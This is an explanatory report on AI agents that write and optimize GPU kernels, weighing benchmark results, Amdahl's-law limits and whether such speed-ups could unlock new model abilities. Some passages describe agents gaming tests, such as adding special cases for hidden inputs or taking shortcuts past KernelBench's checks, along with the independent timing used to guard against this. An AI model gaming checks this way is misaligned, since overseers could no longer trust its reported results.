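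A tighter error tolerance can raise the reported speed-up. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average speed-up on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times. The kernels hadn't changed, but the tighter limit excluded from the average many slow ones that add up long lists of numbers in a different order from PyTorch.

The figure of 0.88 also applies only to 32-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, which are more typical of large models, PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default. In that setting, GPT-5.5's code ran at 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the chains and 1.12 times on whole networks, but still only 0.90 times on single operations. These gains came largely from fusion, which PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, can do automatically for many operations. The comparison was with PyTorch running one operation at a time, so an engineer who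 already uses the compiler would probably gain less.

Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5's kernels reduced peak memory use by a factor of only 1.12 on average, and that 28% of them increased it. FlashAttention reduced the memory for attention by a factor of about 20 at 4,096 tokens. The models in this test were optimizing for speed rather than memory, so the result is weak evidence of what a search for memory savings would find.

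### What one attempt leaves out

The models in KernelBench-Verified couldn't compile, time or revise their kernels. Zhang and colleagues expect feedback from compiling and timing to improve both correctness and speed, and they cite CUDA Agent as a system that already shows this. Dai, Wu and colleagues trained CUDA Agent with large-scale reinforcement learning to write kernels as an agent. The 0.88 times result came from models without this feedback, so it doesn't refute the speed-ups reported for CUDA Agent or the other agentic systems.

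Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the same hundred chains, with and without their full system, also called LLM4LLM. A single attempt by the model alone was correct 46% of the time and averaged 0.56 times PyTorch's speed. The full system, which gave the model feedback and a budget of 15 trials, solved all hundred problems and averaged 2.15 times PyTorch's speed, or 1.91 times that of compiled PyTorch programs. These tests relied on KernelBench to catch cheating, so some of the gain could still come from shortcuts.

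Feedback also gives an agent more chances to find a loophole. If it learns which hidden inputs its kernel failed on, it can add a special case for them without fixing the underlying mistake. In the JustGoal tests, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by checking and timing every kernel themselves after the agent had finished. They also compared the kernels with libraries that experts maintain. JustGoal's lead on eight of ten operations is therefore much better evidence than a high KernelBench score.

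### Why a faster kernel speeds up the whole by less

Suppose a kernel takes a share *f* of a program's running time, and a new version is *k* times as fast. The rest of the program still takes 1 − *f* of the original time, and the kernel now takes *f*/*k*. The whole program therefore becomes

1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. It gives the following speed-ups for the whole program:

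| Kernel's share of the time | Kernel 1.1× as fast | 2× as fast | 10× as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.005× | 1.03× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 20% | 1.02× | 1.11× | 1.22× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.05× | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.09× | 1.82× | 5.3× | 10× |

If a component takes a fraction *f* of the running time and becomes *k* times as fast, the share of total time saved is *f*(1 − 1/*k*). AlphaEvolve made Gemini's matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, so *k* is 1.23 and 1 − 1/*k* is about 0.19. Training time fell by 1%, so the kernel must have taken about 5% of it, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%.

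AVO's attention kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 in the forward pass. If that pass takes a fifth of a model's running time, the new kernel saves at most 0.2 × (1 − 1/1.105), or about 2%, of the total. The average gain in a broader set of tests was 3%, which would save about 0.6%.

A faster attention kernel can be nearly worthless for short texts but valuable for long ones, because attention's share of training time grows with the length of the text. When FlashAttention-2 roughly doubled the speed of attention, training sped up by 4% at 2,000 tokens and 29% at 8,000. By Amdahl's law, attention had taken up roughly 7% of the training time at the shorter length and 45% at the longer one. These estimates are rough because the speed-up of attention itself also varied with length.

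The law also helps to catch errors. For one chain of operations in 16-bit arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the matrix multiplication takes about 0.4 milliseconds and the operations after it take about 0.15. Removing the later operations would make the chain 1.38 times as fast, but they report 1.70 times for a kernel that used the same library for the multiplication. Either the estimated times are too rough or something else changed.

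A search can speed up the whole program more by improving many kernels instead of one. If several kernels together take 80% of the running time, making each of them 10% faster would make the whole program about 8% faster. Amazon's system, with its thousand parallel sessions, could do this. The rest of the time often goes to moving data between chips or waiting for that data, which a single-GPU benchmark like KernelBench doesn't measure.

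### When a kernel behaves differently inside a model

Amdahl's law assumes that a kernel is as fast inside the model as in the test, and that it doesn't affect anything else. Zeng and colleagues describe a new kernel for a layer of an image-recognition network. It was much faster than the original when tested alone, but it made the whole network slower. In the test, both versions had to load their inputs from the GPU's main memory. In the network, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in fast cache memory. The original version benefited from this, and the new kernel's way of reading memory was no longer an advantage.

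The JustGoal tests also emptied the GPU's cache before each measurement. This makes timings repeatable and treats all kernels alike, but the results don't show how much of each speed-up would remain in a real model.

Zeng and colleagues found other problems that appeared only after installation. One kernel read past the end of its data. Nobody noticed in the separate test because the neighbouring memory happened to be readable, but the mistake could crash the program in the full model. Another kernel sped up attention only while the model processed the prompt. The program fell back on the old code when the model generated an answer one token at a time. AVO's gains presumably have the same limitation, because its tests covered attention over whole sequences.

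Occasionally a kernel matters more than its share of the time suggests, as Reflection's normalization kernel did by holding up other kernels.

### Results for whole models

LLM4LLM accepts a kernel only after installing it in the model and measuring the complete task. Zeng and colleagues tested it on ten language models and report average speed-ups of 3.9 times on an A100 and 7.0 times on an H100. Much of this comes from models other than Transformers, such as the smallest Mamba model, which became 33 times faster on the H100. The four Transformers, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2 series, averaged 2.2 times on the A100 and 2.5 times on the H100.

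The baseline was again PyTorch running one operation at a time. For Mamba, that baseline lacks the fast scan that Gu and Dao wrote in 2023, which few people would run the model without. In separate tests against such expert kernels, LLM4LLM sometimes matched or beat them on Mamba's main component, while FlashAttention remained faster in some of the attention tests. Most of the 33-fold gain was therefore probably available to anyone who installed the existing kernel.

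Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports production results for an agent of the same name. The agent raised the throughput of Andromeda, an advertising model, by more than 60% on Nvidia GPUs. Meta had already optimized the model with torch.compile and the chipmakers' libraries, so this baseline is much stronger. On MTIA, Meta's own chip, the agent raised the training throughput of another advertising model by more than 25%.

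A 60% rise in throughput cuts the time per request by 37.5%, so the kernels that the agent replaced must have taken up at least that share of the original time, far more than the 5% in the Gemini case. Advertising models use many unusual operations that the standard libraries don't cover. The accompanying paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), counts more than 200 of them for preparing the data alone and reports speed-ups of up to 17 times over PyTorch for individual uses. The gains were probably so large because few people had ever optimized these kernels.

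For some of these operations, having a kernel at all matters more than having a fast one. If a chip lacks a kernel for one preparation step, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. For one model on MTIA, the extra network traffic took 10 to 20 milliseconds out of a time limit of under 100 milliseconds. A mediocre kernel that keeps all the work on one chip avoids this traffic, so it can save more time than its own running time would suggest.

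The gains depend heavily on what the AI had to beat:

| System | Gain for the whole system | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini training (AlphaEvolve) | 1% less time | kernel tuned by Google's engineers |
| Andromeda on Nvidia GPUs (Meta) | over 60% more throughput | torch.compile and vendor libraries |
| Advertising model's training on MTIA (Meta) | over 25% more throughput | not stated |
| Four Transformers on an H100 (Zeng and colleagues) | 1.9–3.8× as fast | PyTorch, one operation at a time |
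| Six other language models on an H100 (Zeng and colleagues) | 6.3–33× as fast | PyTorch, one operation at a time |

Only the Gemini result concerns the training of a leading language model on code that experts had already tuned. It is also the smallest.

### Which claims to believe

Arithmetic can rule out the most extreme claims. The ReLU problem has 1.6 billion inputs of 4 bytes each, so reading them and writing the outputs moves about 12.9 gigabytes. The H200 in Zhang and colleagues' tests moves at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel that does all this work could be 374 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second.

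A smaller reported speed-up needs more evidence. Someone other than the agent should time the kernel against the best available one, with the usual hardware settings switched on, and check it on inputs the agent has never seen. Installing the kernel in real software is a further test, which *KernelGenBench* (2026) partly automates by substituting each generated kernel for the original operation in PyTorch. For training, the developer should also compare two runs that differ only in the kernel, because small numerical errors can build up over thousands of steps without showing in any single output.

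None of the main results meets all of these conditions. Google measured its gain in real training, but the figures are self-reported. Meta compared whole models with a strong baseline, but didn't explain in its post how it took the measurements. The JustGoal team confirmed AVO's lead over FlashAttention-4 in its own timings, but only for the kernel alone. LLM4LLM has published its code and timed complete models, but mostly against a baseline that few companies would use in production.

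## Where could an AI-found optimization unlock a new ability?

An AI-found optimization is most likely to unlock a new ability where people have done little engineering, or where memory, communication or waiting time still keeps developers from trying something. Optimizing a mature kernel, such as attention on Nvidia's chips, is unlikely to do so because there is little speed left to gain. There is no clear case so far. The main published results for AlphaEvolve, AVO, JustGoal and KernelEvolve show faster or more efficient computation, not a model doing something that no comparable model had done.

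There may still be a case that no one has noticed, because those tests measured speed and accuracy rather than what a model could do. Substrate's larger lithography simulations don't count because they aren't an ability of an AI model.

### Little speed left in mature kernels

AVO's best attention kernel performs 1,668 trillion operations a second on a B200. Nvidia lists a peak of 36 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second for a server with eight of these chips, or 4,500 trillion per chip, but that figure includes arithmetic the chip can skip when half of a matrix consists of zeros in a regular pattern. Ordinary attention has no such pattern, so its peak is half that, or 2,250 trillion per chip. The kernel reaches 74% of this peak, so a perfect kernel would be at most 1.35 times as fast.

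A perfect kernel would let a developer process texts only about 16% longer in the same time. The practical gain is smaller. If a B200 can sustain 80 to 85% of its advertised peak speed, a better kernel could run only 8 to 15% faster.

The first FlashAttention had much more room to speed up attention. In Dao and colleagues' test on an A100, standard attention took 41.7 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes. The usual formula counts 4*N*²*d* operations per head in the forward pass and twice as many in the backward pass. For 64 sequences with 16 heads each, the total is about 825 billion operations. Standard attention therefore ran at about 20 trillion operations a second, or 6% of the A100's peak. (The paper's own, much lower count would give less than 1%.) Even on the higher count, a kernel running at peak speed would have been about sixteen times as fast. Standard attention also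 stored the full score table, and once one kernel has removed that table, later kernels can't repeat the gain.

*AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ceiling on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The agents made no further gains on one kernel after the seventh round, when its speed had reached about 82% of the highest the hardware allows. They kept trying substantially different versions, so they probably stalled because little room for improvement was left, not because they had run out of ideas.

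These ceilings apply to one operation on one chip. A different architecture or a new chip can start from a much lower baseline.

### Architectures that lack fast kernels

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas can succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. One of her examples is the capsule network, a design for recognizing images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs, which work best on large matrix multiplications.

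Suppose a new architecture needs half as many operations as a Transformer to reach the same quality, but its kernels use 10% of the chip's peak while the Transformer's use 50%. Training it then takes 2.5 times as much chip time as training the Transformer, and its inventors will probably give up. If somebody writes kernels that reach 40% without changing the architecture's mathematics, training it takes 0.63 times as much chip time as training the Transformer.

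AI could help because writing fast kernels for an untested idea takes a long time. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize one kernel for one type of chip, and few researchers can spend that long on a design that may fail. JustGoal wrote its Gated DeltaNet kernel in 8.9 hours. At that rate, a laboratory could test many more architectures with reasonably fast kernels.

The speed-ups for alternatives to standard attention support this. In the JustGoal tests, Chen and colleagues timed the kernels of several AI systems against human-maintained libraries on a B200:

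| Operation | Fastest AI-written kernel, compared with the library |
|---|---|
| Standard attention, forward pass | 1.18× (AVO) |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1.27× (CAKE, another kernel-writing agent) |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 1.72× (another agent; JustGoal reached 1.66×) |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.34× (JustGoal) |

Kimi Delta Attention is newer than the related Gated DeltaNet, but its gain was smaller. The size of the gain probably depends more on how much work people have already put into a kernel than on how recent the architecture is.

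A faster kernel also allows a larger increase in text length with Gated DeltaNet than with standard attention. Gated DeltaNet's computation grows in proportion to the text's length, so a kernel twice as fast can process texts twice as long in the same time, compared with 1.4 times as long for standard attention. However, AVO achieved its 4.1-fold speed-up for Gated DeltaNet at 4,096 tokens, the shortest length that Chen and colleagues tested. The speed-up also applied only to the forward pass, so training would gain less.

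The main objection is that these architectures hadn't lost the hardware lottery. AVO's Gated DeltaNet settings came from Qwen3-Next, a language model that Alibaba had already trained, and DeepSeek had written kernels for its own sparse attention. A design that has lost the lottery has no competitive kernel and no large model, and none of these searches started from such a design. Even with a fast kernel, somebody would have to pay for a large training run, and the resulting model might have no new abilities. Mamba's scan made a new architecture practical but didn't give it abilities that Transformers lacked.

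On this route, the AI would contribute a quick implementation of an architecture. People came up with the architecture in all of these cases.

### Attention for tables

Schambach, Biehl and Thelin (2026), in *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models*, tested AI agents on an architecture that standard kernels fit badly. Tabular models predict missing entries in a table, such as whether a customer will cancel a contract. Many alternate between column attention, which relates the features of one customer, such as age and income, and row attention, which compares customers on one feature.

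A language model processes one long sequence, while column attention processes a great many short ones. For a sequence of *N* tokens, each attention head performs 4*N*²*d* operations. It has to move at least 8*Nd* bytes, because the queries, keys, values and outputs each contain *Nd* numbers of two bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore

4*N*²*d* ÷ 8*Nd* = *N*/2

A table with 16 to 256 columns gives 8 to 128 operations per byte, so column attention is memory-bound on an H100, whose break-even is about 295. (Schambach and colleagues put the break-even near 500, apparently because they used Nvidia's peak for matrices with many zeros, but the conclusion is the same.)

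Row attention compares entries that lie far apart in memory, and some kernels need a contiguous copy of them first. On the H100, this copying ran at 1.45 terabytes a second at most, less than half the chip's bandwidth. FlashAttention-3 can read the scattered entries directly, which is the main reason it was around 1.5 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN library on row attention.

Some tabular models can't use the newest kernels. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 requires a head size of at least 64, while TabPFNv2 uses 32 and TabICL uses 16. Small head sizes look like a promising place for an AI-written kernel.

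The researchers gave eight Claude Code agents a B200 each and 24 hours to adapt FlashAttention-4. Four worked on row attention and four on column attention. In each group, two agents followed a list of priorities and the other two could explore freely.

The best agent raised the throughput of column attention by 11 to 14% for tables with more than 256 columns. One of its five changes merged two passes over the scores into one. Another made the kernel fetch at most four key and value blocks ahead instead of ten, because such short sequences don't need more. The new kernel was slower than the original on narrower tables. No agent achieved a reproducible gain on row attention, and the individual gains disappeared when the researchers merged changes from several agents. The agents with a list of priorities found most of the improvements. All the agents tended to drift towards adjusting numerical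 settings, even though their instructions discouraged it.

The gain is smaller than it looks, because cuDNN was already faster than FlashAttention-4 on wide tables, and the new kernel roughly matched cuDNN's speed. All eight agents worked on models with a head size of 64, which FlashAttention-4 already supported, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could write a kernel for head sizes that FlashAttention-4 doesn't support. Other libraries can run models with those head sizes anyway.

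For comparison, the researchers sped up TabPFN-v2.6 on an H100 by choosing the best existing kernel for each kind of attention and table size. This made predictions 7.4% faster on average and up to 30% faster on some tables. So far, choosing among human-written kernels seems to help tabular models about as much as a day of AI search, and neither has given them a new ability.

### New and unusual chips

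A missing kernel can stop a model from running on a chip. Meta uses more than 1,500 models to rank advertisements, and runs them on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips. The number of kernels it needs grows as the number of operations times the number of chip types, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

The most troublesome gaps are often in minor operations that prepare the data. Meta compared two ways of serving a model on MTIA. 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds when the machines that sent the requests also prepared the data, and within 97 milliseconds, just under the limit of 100, when separate servers prepared it. Neither arrangement prepared the data on the MTIA chip itself, so the comparison measures the delay that separate servers add, not the time the AI-written kernels saved.

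KernelEvolve can write kernels for Meta's MTIA chip even though its language models weren't trained on the chip's documentation, because Meta supplies the documentation during the search. It produced correct kernels for 160 basic operations on three kinds of chip. Many of these operations are simple, but a chip must support them before it can run most models.

The gains were largest on the chip with the least mature software. Meta had KernelEvolve write a kernel for a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a filter along a user's history of events. It compared the result with PyTorch's direct method and with a common workaround that treats the data as an image:

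| Chip | Speed compared with the direct method | Speed compared with the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

These figures are for the input shape that Meta uses in production. On a much larger shape, the H100 kernel was about half as fast as the workaround, so Meta keeps the library versions installed and uses them when they are faster.

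The AccelOpt results support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues collected 14 kernels used in language models for Trainium, most of which Amazon's compiler had generated. They estimated each kernel's shortest possible running time as the largest of three values: the time for moving data, for matrix multiplications and for all other arithmetic. Dividing that estimate by the measured time gives the share of peak speed the kernel reaches.

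In each round, one AccelOpt agent proposes 12 plans for each of the six best kernels so far, and another makes two attempts at each plan. A third agent summarizes what worked and what failed for the next round. After 16 rounds, the average share of peak speed rose by 12 percentage points to 61% on Trainium 1, and by 14 points to 59% on Trainium 2. On a Mamba kernel, AccelOpt reached 54.6%, compared with 52.7% for the best version in Amazon's tutorial.

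People would probably have achieved much of this eventually. Zhang and colleagues note that attention kernels took about two years after the H100's release to approach the chip's peak performance. If agents cut that to weeks, developers could use a new chip efficiently for most of its working life. They could also switch chip suppliers more easily, which might make computing power cheaper.

This route usually wouldn't unlock a new ability, because a model that is new to one chip can usually already run on another. Meta's advertising models could run on other hardware, and the Trainium kernels came from existing language models. Unlocking a new ability would require a chip that can do something no other chip can. Cerebras and Groq, for example, build chips that keep a model's weights in on-chip memory, which lets them generate text much faster than a GPU. If such a chip lacked only a few kernels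 to run a new kind of model, an agent could make that model possible by writing them. The key idea would still be the chip's design, and the AI would only have supplied the missing software sooner.

### Memory and communication

FlashAttention mattered most because it made attention's memory use grow with sequence length, *N*, rather than with *N*². A change of this kind can raise a limit by a factor of ten or more, which speeding up a well-tuned kernel cannot do. For attention on a single chip, FlashAttention has already achieved most of the possible gain of this kind.

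Other operations have had similar changes. During training, a program normally keeps every layer's intermediate results for the backward pass. With checkpointing, it keeps only some of them and recomputes the rest when it needs them. In a model with 64 layers, it can save the results of every eighth layer and recompute eight layers at a time, so it holds about 16 layers' results at once instead of 64. In general, memory grows as the square root of the number of layers, and the recomputation adds roughly one forward pass.

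AccelOpt found a small improvement in the same spirit. One of its kernels multiplies matrices and then applies a softmax. The original version computed some values in one loop and used them again in another. They didn't fit in on-chip memory in the meantime, so the program wrote them to slow memory and read them back. The agents fixed this in two steps:

1. They recomputed the values in the second loop instead of storing them. This removed the slow memory traffic but added a matrix multiplication.
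2. They reorganized the loops so that the kernel needed neither the stored values nor the extra multiplication.

FlashAttention also recomputes values and reorders the work to avoid slow memory. The result suggests that agents can find this kind of change without step-by-step guidance. But the language models had probably read about FlashAttention in training. Zhang and colleagues also report only that the kernel became faster, not that it could handle larger inputs.

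Communication between chips is less explored. A large training run spends much of its time passing data between GPUs, and a method whose traffic grew more slowly with the number of chips might make much longer texts or larger models practical. Most kernel searches leave out communication. AccelOpt, for example, optimizes kernels for a single core, though Zhang and colleagues think the same approach could work for communication. Magellan's search for ways to split a model among TPUs accounted for communication but produced no measured speed-up of a real model.

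Testing is also much more expensive at this scale. AccelOpt tries up to 144 kernels in each of 16 rounds, or about 2,300 per problem. If each test used a thousand B200s for one minute, searching for a solution to one problem would take about 38,000 GPU-hours and cost nearly $80,000 at $2.07 an hour. By comparison, running the language models for AccelOpt's entire benchmark cost $139 in one configuration. A search on many chips would therefore have to rely on simulations or small-scale tests, which can miss the delays that matter in a real run.

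The strongest objection to this route is that much of the memory a model uses, such as the KV cache, holds information the model needs. A kernel can arrange these values more efficiently, but it can't discard them without changing the output. Developers can also avoid many memory limits by using more chips, as they did before ZeRO.

If a large gain is still possible, it would need a new algorithm, so the AI would have to come up with the idea. This makes it the hardest route for AI and the one most like FlashAttention.

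### The time it takes to practise

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The model generates each attempt as text, one token at a time, so memory bandwidth limits how quickly it can finish.

For every new token the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model generates, an H100 has to read 26 gigabytes of weights as well as the cache of earlier tokens. Over an attempt of 50,000 tokens, the cache averages about 20 gigabytes, so the chip reads roughly 46 gigabytes per token. At 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes 14 milliseconds, and the whole attempt takes nearly 12 minutes. If the developer updates the model only after each set of attempts has finished, a thousand updates take at least eight days.

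Buying more GPUs helps less with a limit on waiting time than with a memory limit. Extra GPUs can run more attempts at once, but this doesn't make each attempt faster. Splitting the model across several chips does, because it combines their bandwidth, but only until the time the chips need to exchange results outweighs the gain. This makes a limit on waiting time a better candidate for an optimization that unlocks a new ability.

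AI agents have already sped up kernels for generating text. On 24 kernels for the H100, AccelOpt averaged 1.27 times the speed of the best existing Triton versions. Its kernel for computing grouped-query attention during generation was 3.19 times as fast as the Triton version, but that gain may partly reflect a weak baseline, since hand-tuned kernels in lower-level languages may be faster than the Triton versions. AVO's kernels were about 31% faster than those of the strongest earlier AI search on three attention tasks, two of them from generation.

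No kernel can generate text faster than the memory delivers the weights, but a better algorithm can generate several tokens each time the weights are read. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the 12-minute attempt takes about four minutes, plus the time the small model needs. People invented this method, and an agent could implement and tune it for a new model, but it would probably need an idea of its own to make attempts several times shorter still.

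Faster generation shortens only part of an attempt, since a coding agent also waits for programs to compile and tests to run. If generation takes 60% of the time, making it twice as fast shortens the attempt by 30%. A new kernel can also cause trouble if it rounds numbers differently from the program that trains the model, a mismatch Reflection had to reduce in Beam. More practice helps only if the developer has suitable tasks and a reliable way to score them.

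AVO and AccelOpt tested these kernels in isolation, so there is no direct evidence that faster generation has given a model a new ability. It could plausibly do so, because an agent can learn from week-long tasks only if its developer can wait for the attempts to finish. In most cases, though, the AI would be speeding up a training method that people had designed.

The need to respond quickly also limits which models can be used, and a speedup may have to be large to change that. In Meta's advertising system, models for the final stage of ranking usually perform 0.2 to 2 billion operations per request, while newer Transformer-based ones need about 80 billion. Both have to answer in under 100 milliseconds. Moving to the Transformer therefore takes at least 40 times as much computation in the same time, but a kernel 1.62 times as fast, like KernelEvolve's convolution on the H100, leaves room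 for at most 1.62 times as much.

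## How likely is a gain of a given size to unlock something?

A gain of a few percent is unlikely to unlock a new ability. If it does, the ability arrives only days or weeks sooner, because the largest developers' computing budgets grow several-fold every year. A threefold gain brings an ability forward by months, and a change in how memory use grows with input length can bring one forward by years. FlashAttention's memory saving is therefore a better guide to what might unlock a new ability than the speed-ups of its successors.

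### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose that training a model to have some ability costs *c* at today's efficiency, and that the developer with the most money has a budget *B*. If *c* is larger than *B*, the ability is out of reach. An optimization that makes the whole training run *s* times as fast lets the same budget buy *s* times as much computation, so it unlocks the ability if

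*B* < *c* ≤ *sB*

If a developer has a budget of $100 million and its run becomes 10.5% faster, it can afford a run that used to cost up to $110.5 million. That is enough for an ability that used to cost $105 million, but not for one that used to cost $200 million.

Nobody has measured how many abilities lie in such a range. The simplest assumption is that they lie evenly along the logarithm of cost, with as many between $100 million and $200 million as between $200 million and $400 million. The expected number unlocked is then proportional to ln *s*. If budgets grow by a factor *g* each year, and this growth alone brings *n* new abilities within reach each year, then

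expected number unlocked = *n* × ln *s* ÷ ln *g*

Suppose that *n* is 12, or one a month, and *g* is 5. Saving 1% of the training time then unlocks 0.075 abilities on average, which means a 7% chance of unlocking at least one. A 10.5% speed-up has a roughly even chance of unlocking at least one, and a threefold speed-up unlocks about eight on average. The value of *n* is arbitrary because it depends on how finely one divides abilities, but the ratios between these averages don't depend on *n*.

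The model overstates how likely small gains are to unlock an ability, because a developer whose budget is 1% too small can usually find the money without the optimization. It also leaves out obstacles other than money. On Path-X, for example, the training method mattered more than the cost of computation.

### What a gain is worth in time

The ratio ln *s* ÷ ln *g* is also the number of years a developer without the optimization would have to wait for growing budgets to provide the same extra computation.

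Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train notable models grows four to five times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use its figure of 4.1 times. With fivefold growth, the conversion is as follows:

| Gain for the whole training run | Speed-up | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% less time, as in Gemini's training | 1.01× | 2 days |
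| 10.5% faster | 1.105× | 23 days |
| From 56% utilization to a perfect 100% | 1.8× | 4 months |
| Threefold | 3× | 8 months |
| From 21% utilization to a perfect 100% | 4.8× | 12 months |

At 4.1 times a year, each of these periods is about 14% longer.

The 10.5% in the table is AVO's best result for a single attention kernel. If that kernel saves about 2% of a whole training run, as in the earlier estimate, it is worth about four days. AVO's average lead over FlashAttention-4 would be worth little more than one day.

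Utilization also limits the combined effect of many such gains. Even if AI agents perfected every kernel and removed every delay, a run like Beam's, at 21% utilization, would get ahead by less than a year of growth.

These periods depend on budgets continuing to grow quickly. If training compute only doubled each year, a 1% saving would equal five days of growth and a threefold gain would equal 19 months. If budgets stopped growing, an ability just out of reach would stay out of reach until somebody found a more efficient method.

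### Why a change in memory scaling is different

FlashAttention's memory saving doesn't fit in the table because it isn't a fixed factor. Suppose textbook attention needs memory *aN*² for a text of *N* tokens, while FlashAttention needs *bN*. A chip with memory *M* can then process √(*M*/*a*) tokens with textbook attention and *M*/*b* with FlashAttention. Quadrupling the memory doubles the first number and quadruples the second, so FlashAttention's advantage grows as chips gain memory.

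In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, the longest feasible input became sixteen times as long. Textbook attention would have needed 256 times as much memory to handle inputs of that length. Nvidia's first A100, from 2020, had 40 gigabytes of memory, and its B200, announced in 2024, has 180. At that rate, a 256-fold increase would take about 15 years. A developer could instead spread the work over 256 times as many chips, but even if computing budgets grew fivefold a year, it would take about three and a half years to afford them.

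Both figures overstate what FlashAttention contributed. The benchmark computed 128 score tables at once, and a programmer could have reached similar lengths without FlashAttention by processing the tables one at a time, though this would have been slow.

A text sixteen times as long also needs 256 times as much arithmetic, so time soon becomes the obstacle once memory no longer is. A more realistic model would therefore have a separate budget for each resource, and a task would be feasible only if it stayed within all of them. A faster kernel, for example, doesn't help if the cache is too large for the chip.

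If one limit stays fixed for years while every other budget grows, it may become the only thing blocking several abilities. Abilities would then not be spread evenly, as the model assumes, and removing that limit could unlock several at once. Something like this may have happened with long contexts. In the post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, Gundlach argues that much systems work is "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing", since it lets developers train models that would otherwise be impractical. The argument is plausible for memory and for communication between chips, which often determine whether a program can run at all. However, Gundlach doesn't test it or discuss how many abilities such work has unlocked.

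### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

The threshold model also assumes that an AI model either has an ability or lacks it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected cases that fit this assumption. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion weights.

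Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer of *L* tokens counts only if every token is correct, the score is about *p*ᴸ. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
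|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the first column but seems to acquire an ability in the second. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement with size looked smooth.

But the strict score is sometimes the one that matters, since a program that is 95% correct may not run. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also found that on some tests, models stay at chance until their loss falls below a certain value, even with smoother scores. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity and measures how badly a model predicts text. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, showed that training a small model directly on a task can reveal an ability that the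 ordinary model doesn't yet show. In some cases, this let them predict a jump from models trained with a quarter of the computation. So an ability may appear suddenly in tests even though a model has been getting closer to it for some time.

Pilz and colleagues accept that a small increase in investment can improve capabilities a great deal, but add that most thresholds are gradual. For example, language models quickly learned to write coherent sentences, but without a discrete jump.

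For small gains, who is right matters less than one might expect. The three largest GPT-3 models had 6.7, 13 and 175 billion weights. They were all trained on the same amount of text, so training computation grew by a factor of about 2 from the first to the second and about 13 from the second to the third. Tests of models this far apart can show that an ability appeared somewhere within a wide range of computation, but not whether 1% more computation would have made a difference at any point in that range.

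A rough calculation suggests that a gain usually wouldn't unlock a new ability. For small Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.093, meaning that the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to compute^−0.093. So 1% more computation removes 0.09% of it, 10.5% more removes 0.9%, and three times as much removes 10%. Suppose that a model gets 90% of tokens right and that its error rate falls in the same proportion as this part of the loss. Its share of correct ten-token answers then rises from 34.9% to 35.2% with a 10.5% gain, and to 38.8% with a threefold gain. Requiring all ten tokens to be right can make progress look abrupt, but even on this measure the smaller gain would hardly be visible.

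A small gain has a small chance of reaching the next ability if abilities arrive in steps, and it makes every ability slightly better if they arrive gradually. Either way, an AI-found kernel that saves 1% looks unimpressive unless it is one of many such gains.

### Whether small gains add up

The best public data on many small gains comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up that averages between 4 and 5% per record. In the time conversion above, a 31-fold gain is worth slightly more than two years of growth, and the contributors took 22 months to achieve it.

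With help from Claude, METR also classified the records by how deep and how original the ideas were. Fairly shallow changes, such as adopting a new library or tuning a setting, and moderately difficult ones together gave a speed-up of about 21 times. Deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5. Ideas imported from papers and libraries gave a speed-up of 6.7 times, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. So small, unoriginal changes can add up to a large gain, at least when a project starts well behind published research.

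The contest can't show whether such gains unlock new abilities, because the target loss never changes. Each record-setting run trains a model of about the same quality in less time. The models are also tiny, and METR warns that tricks that work for a model with 124 million weights may not help one with a hundred billion.

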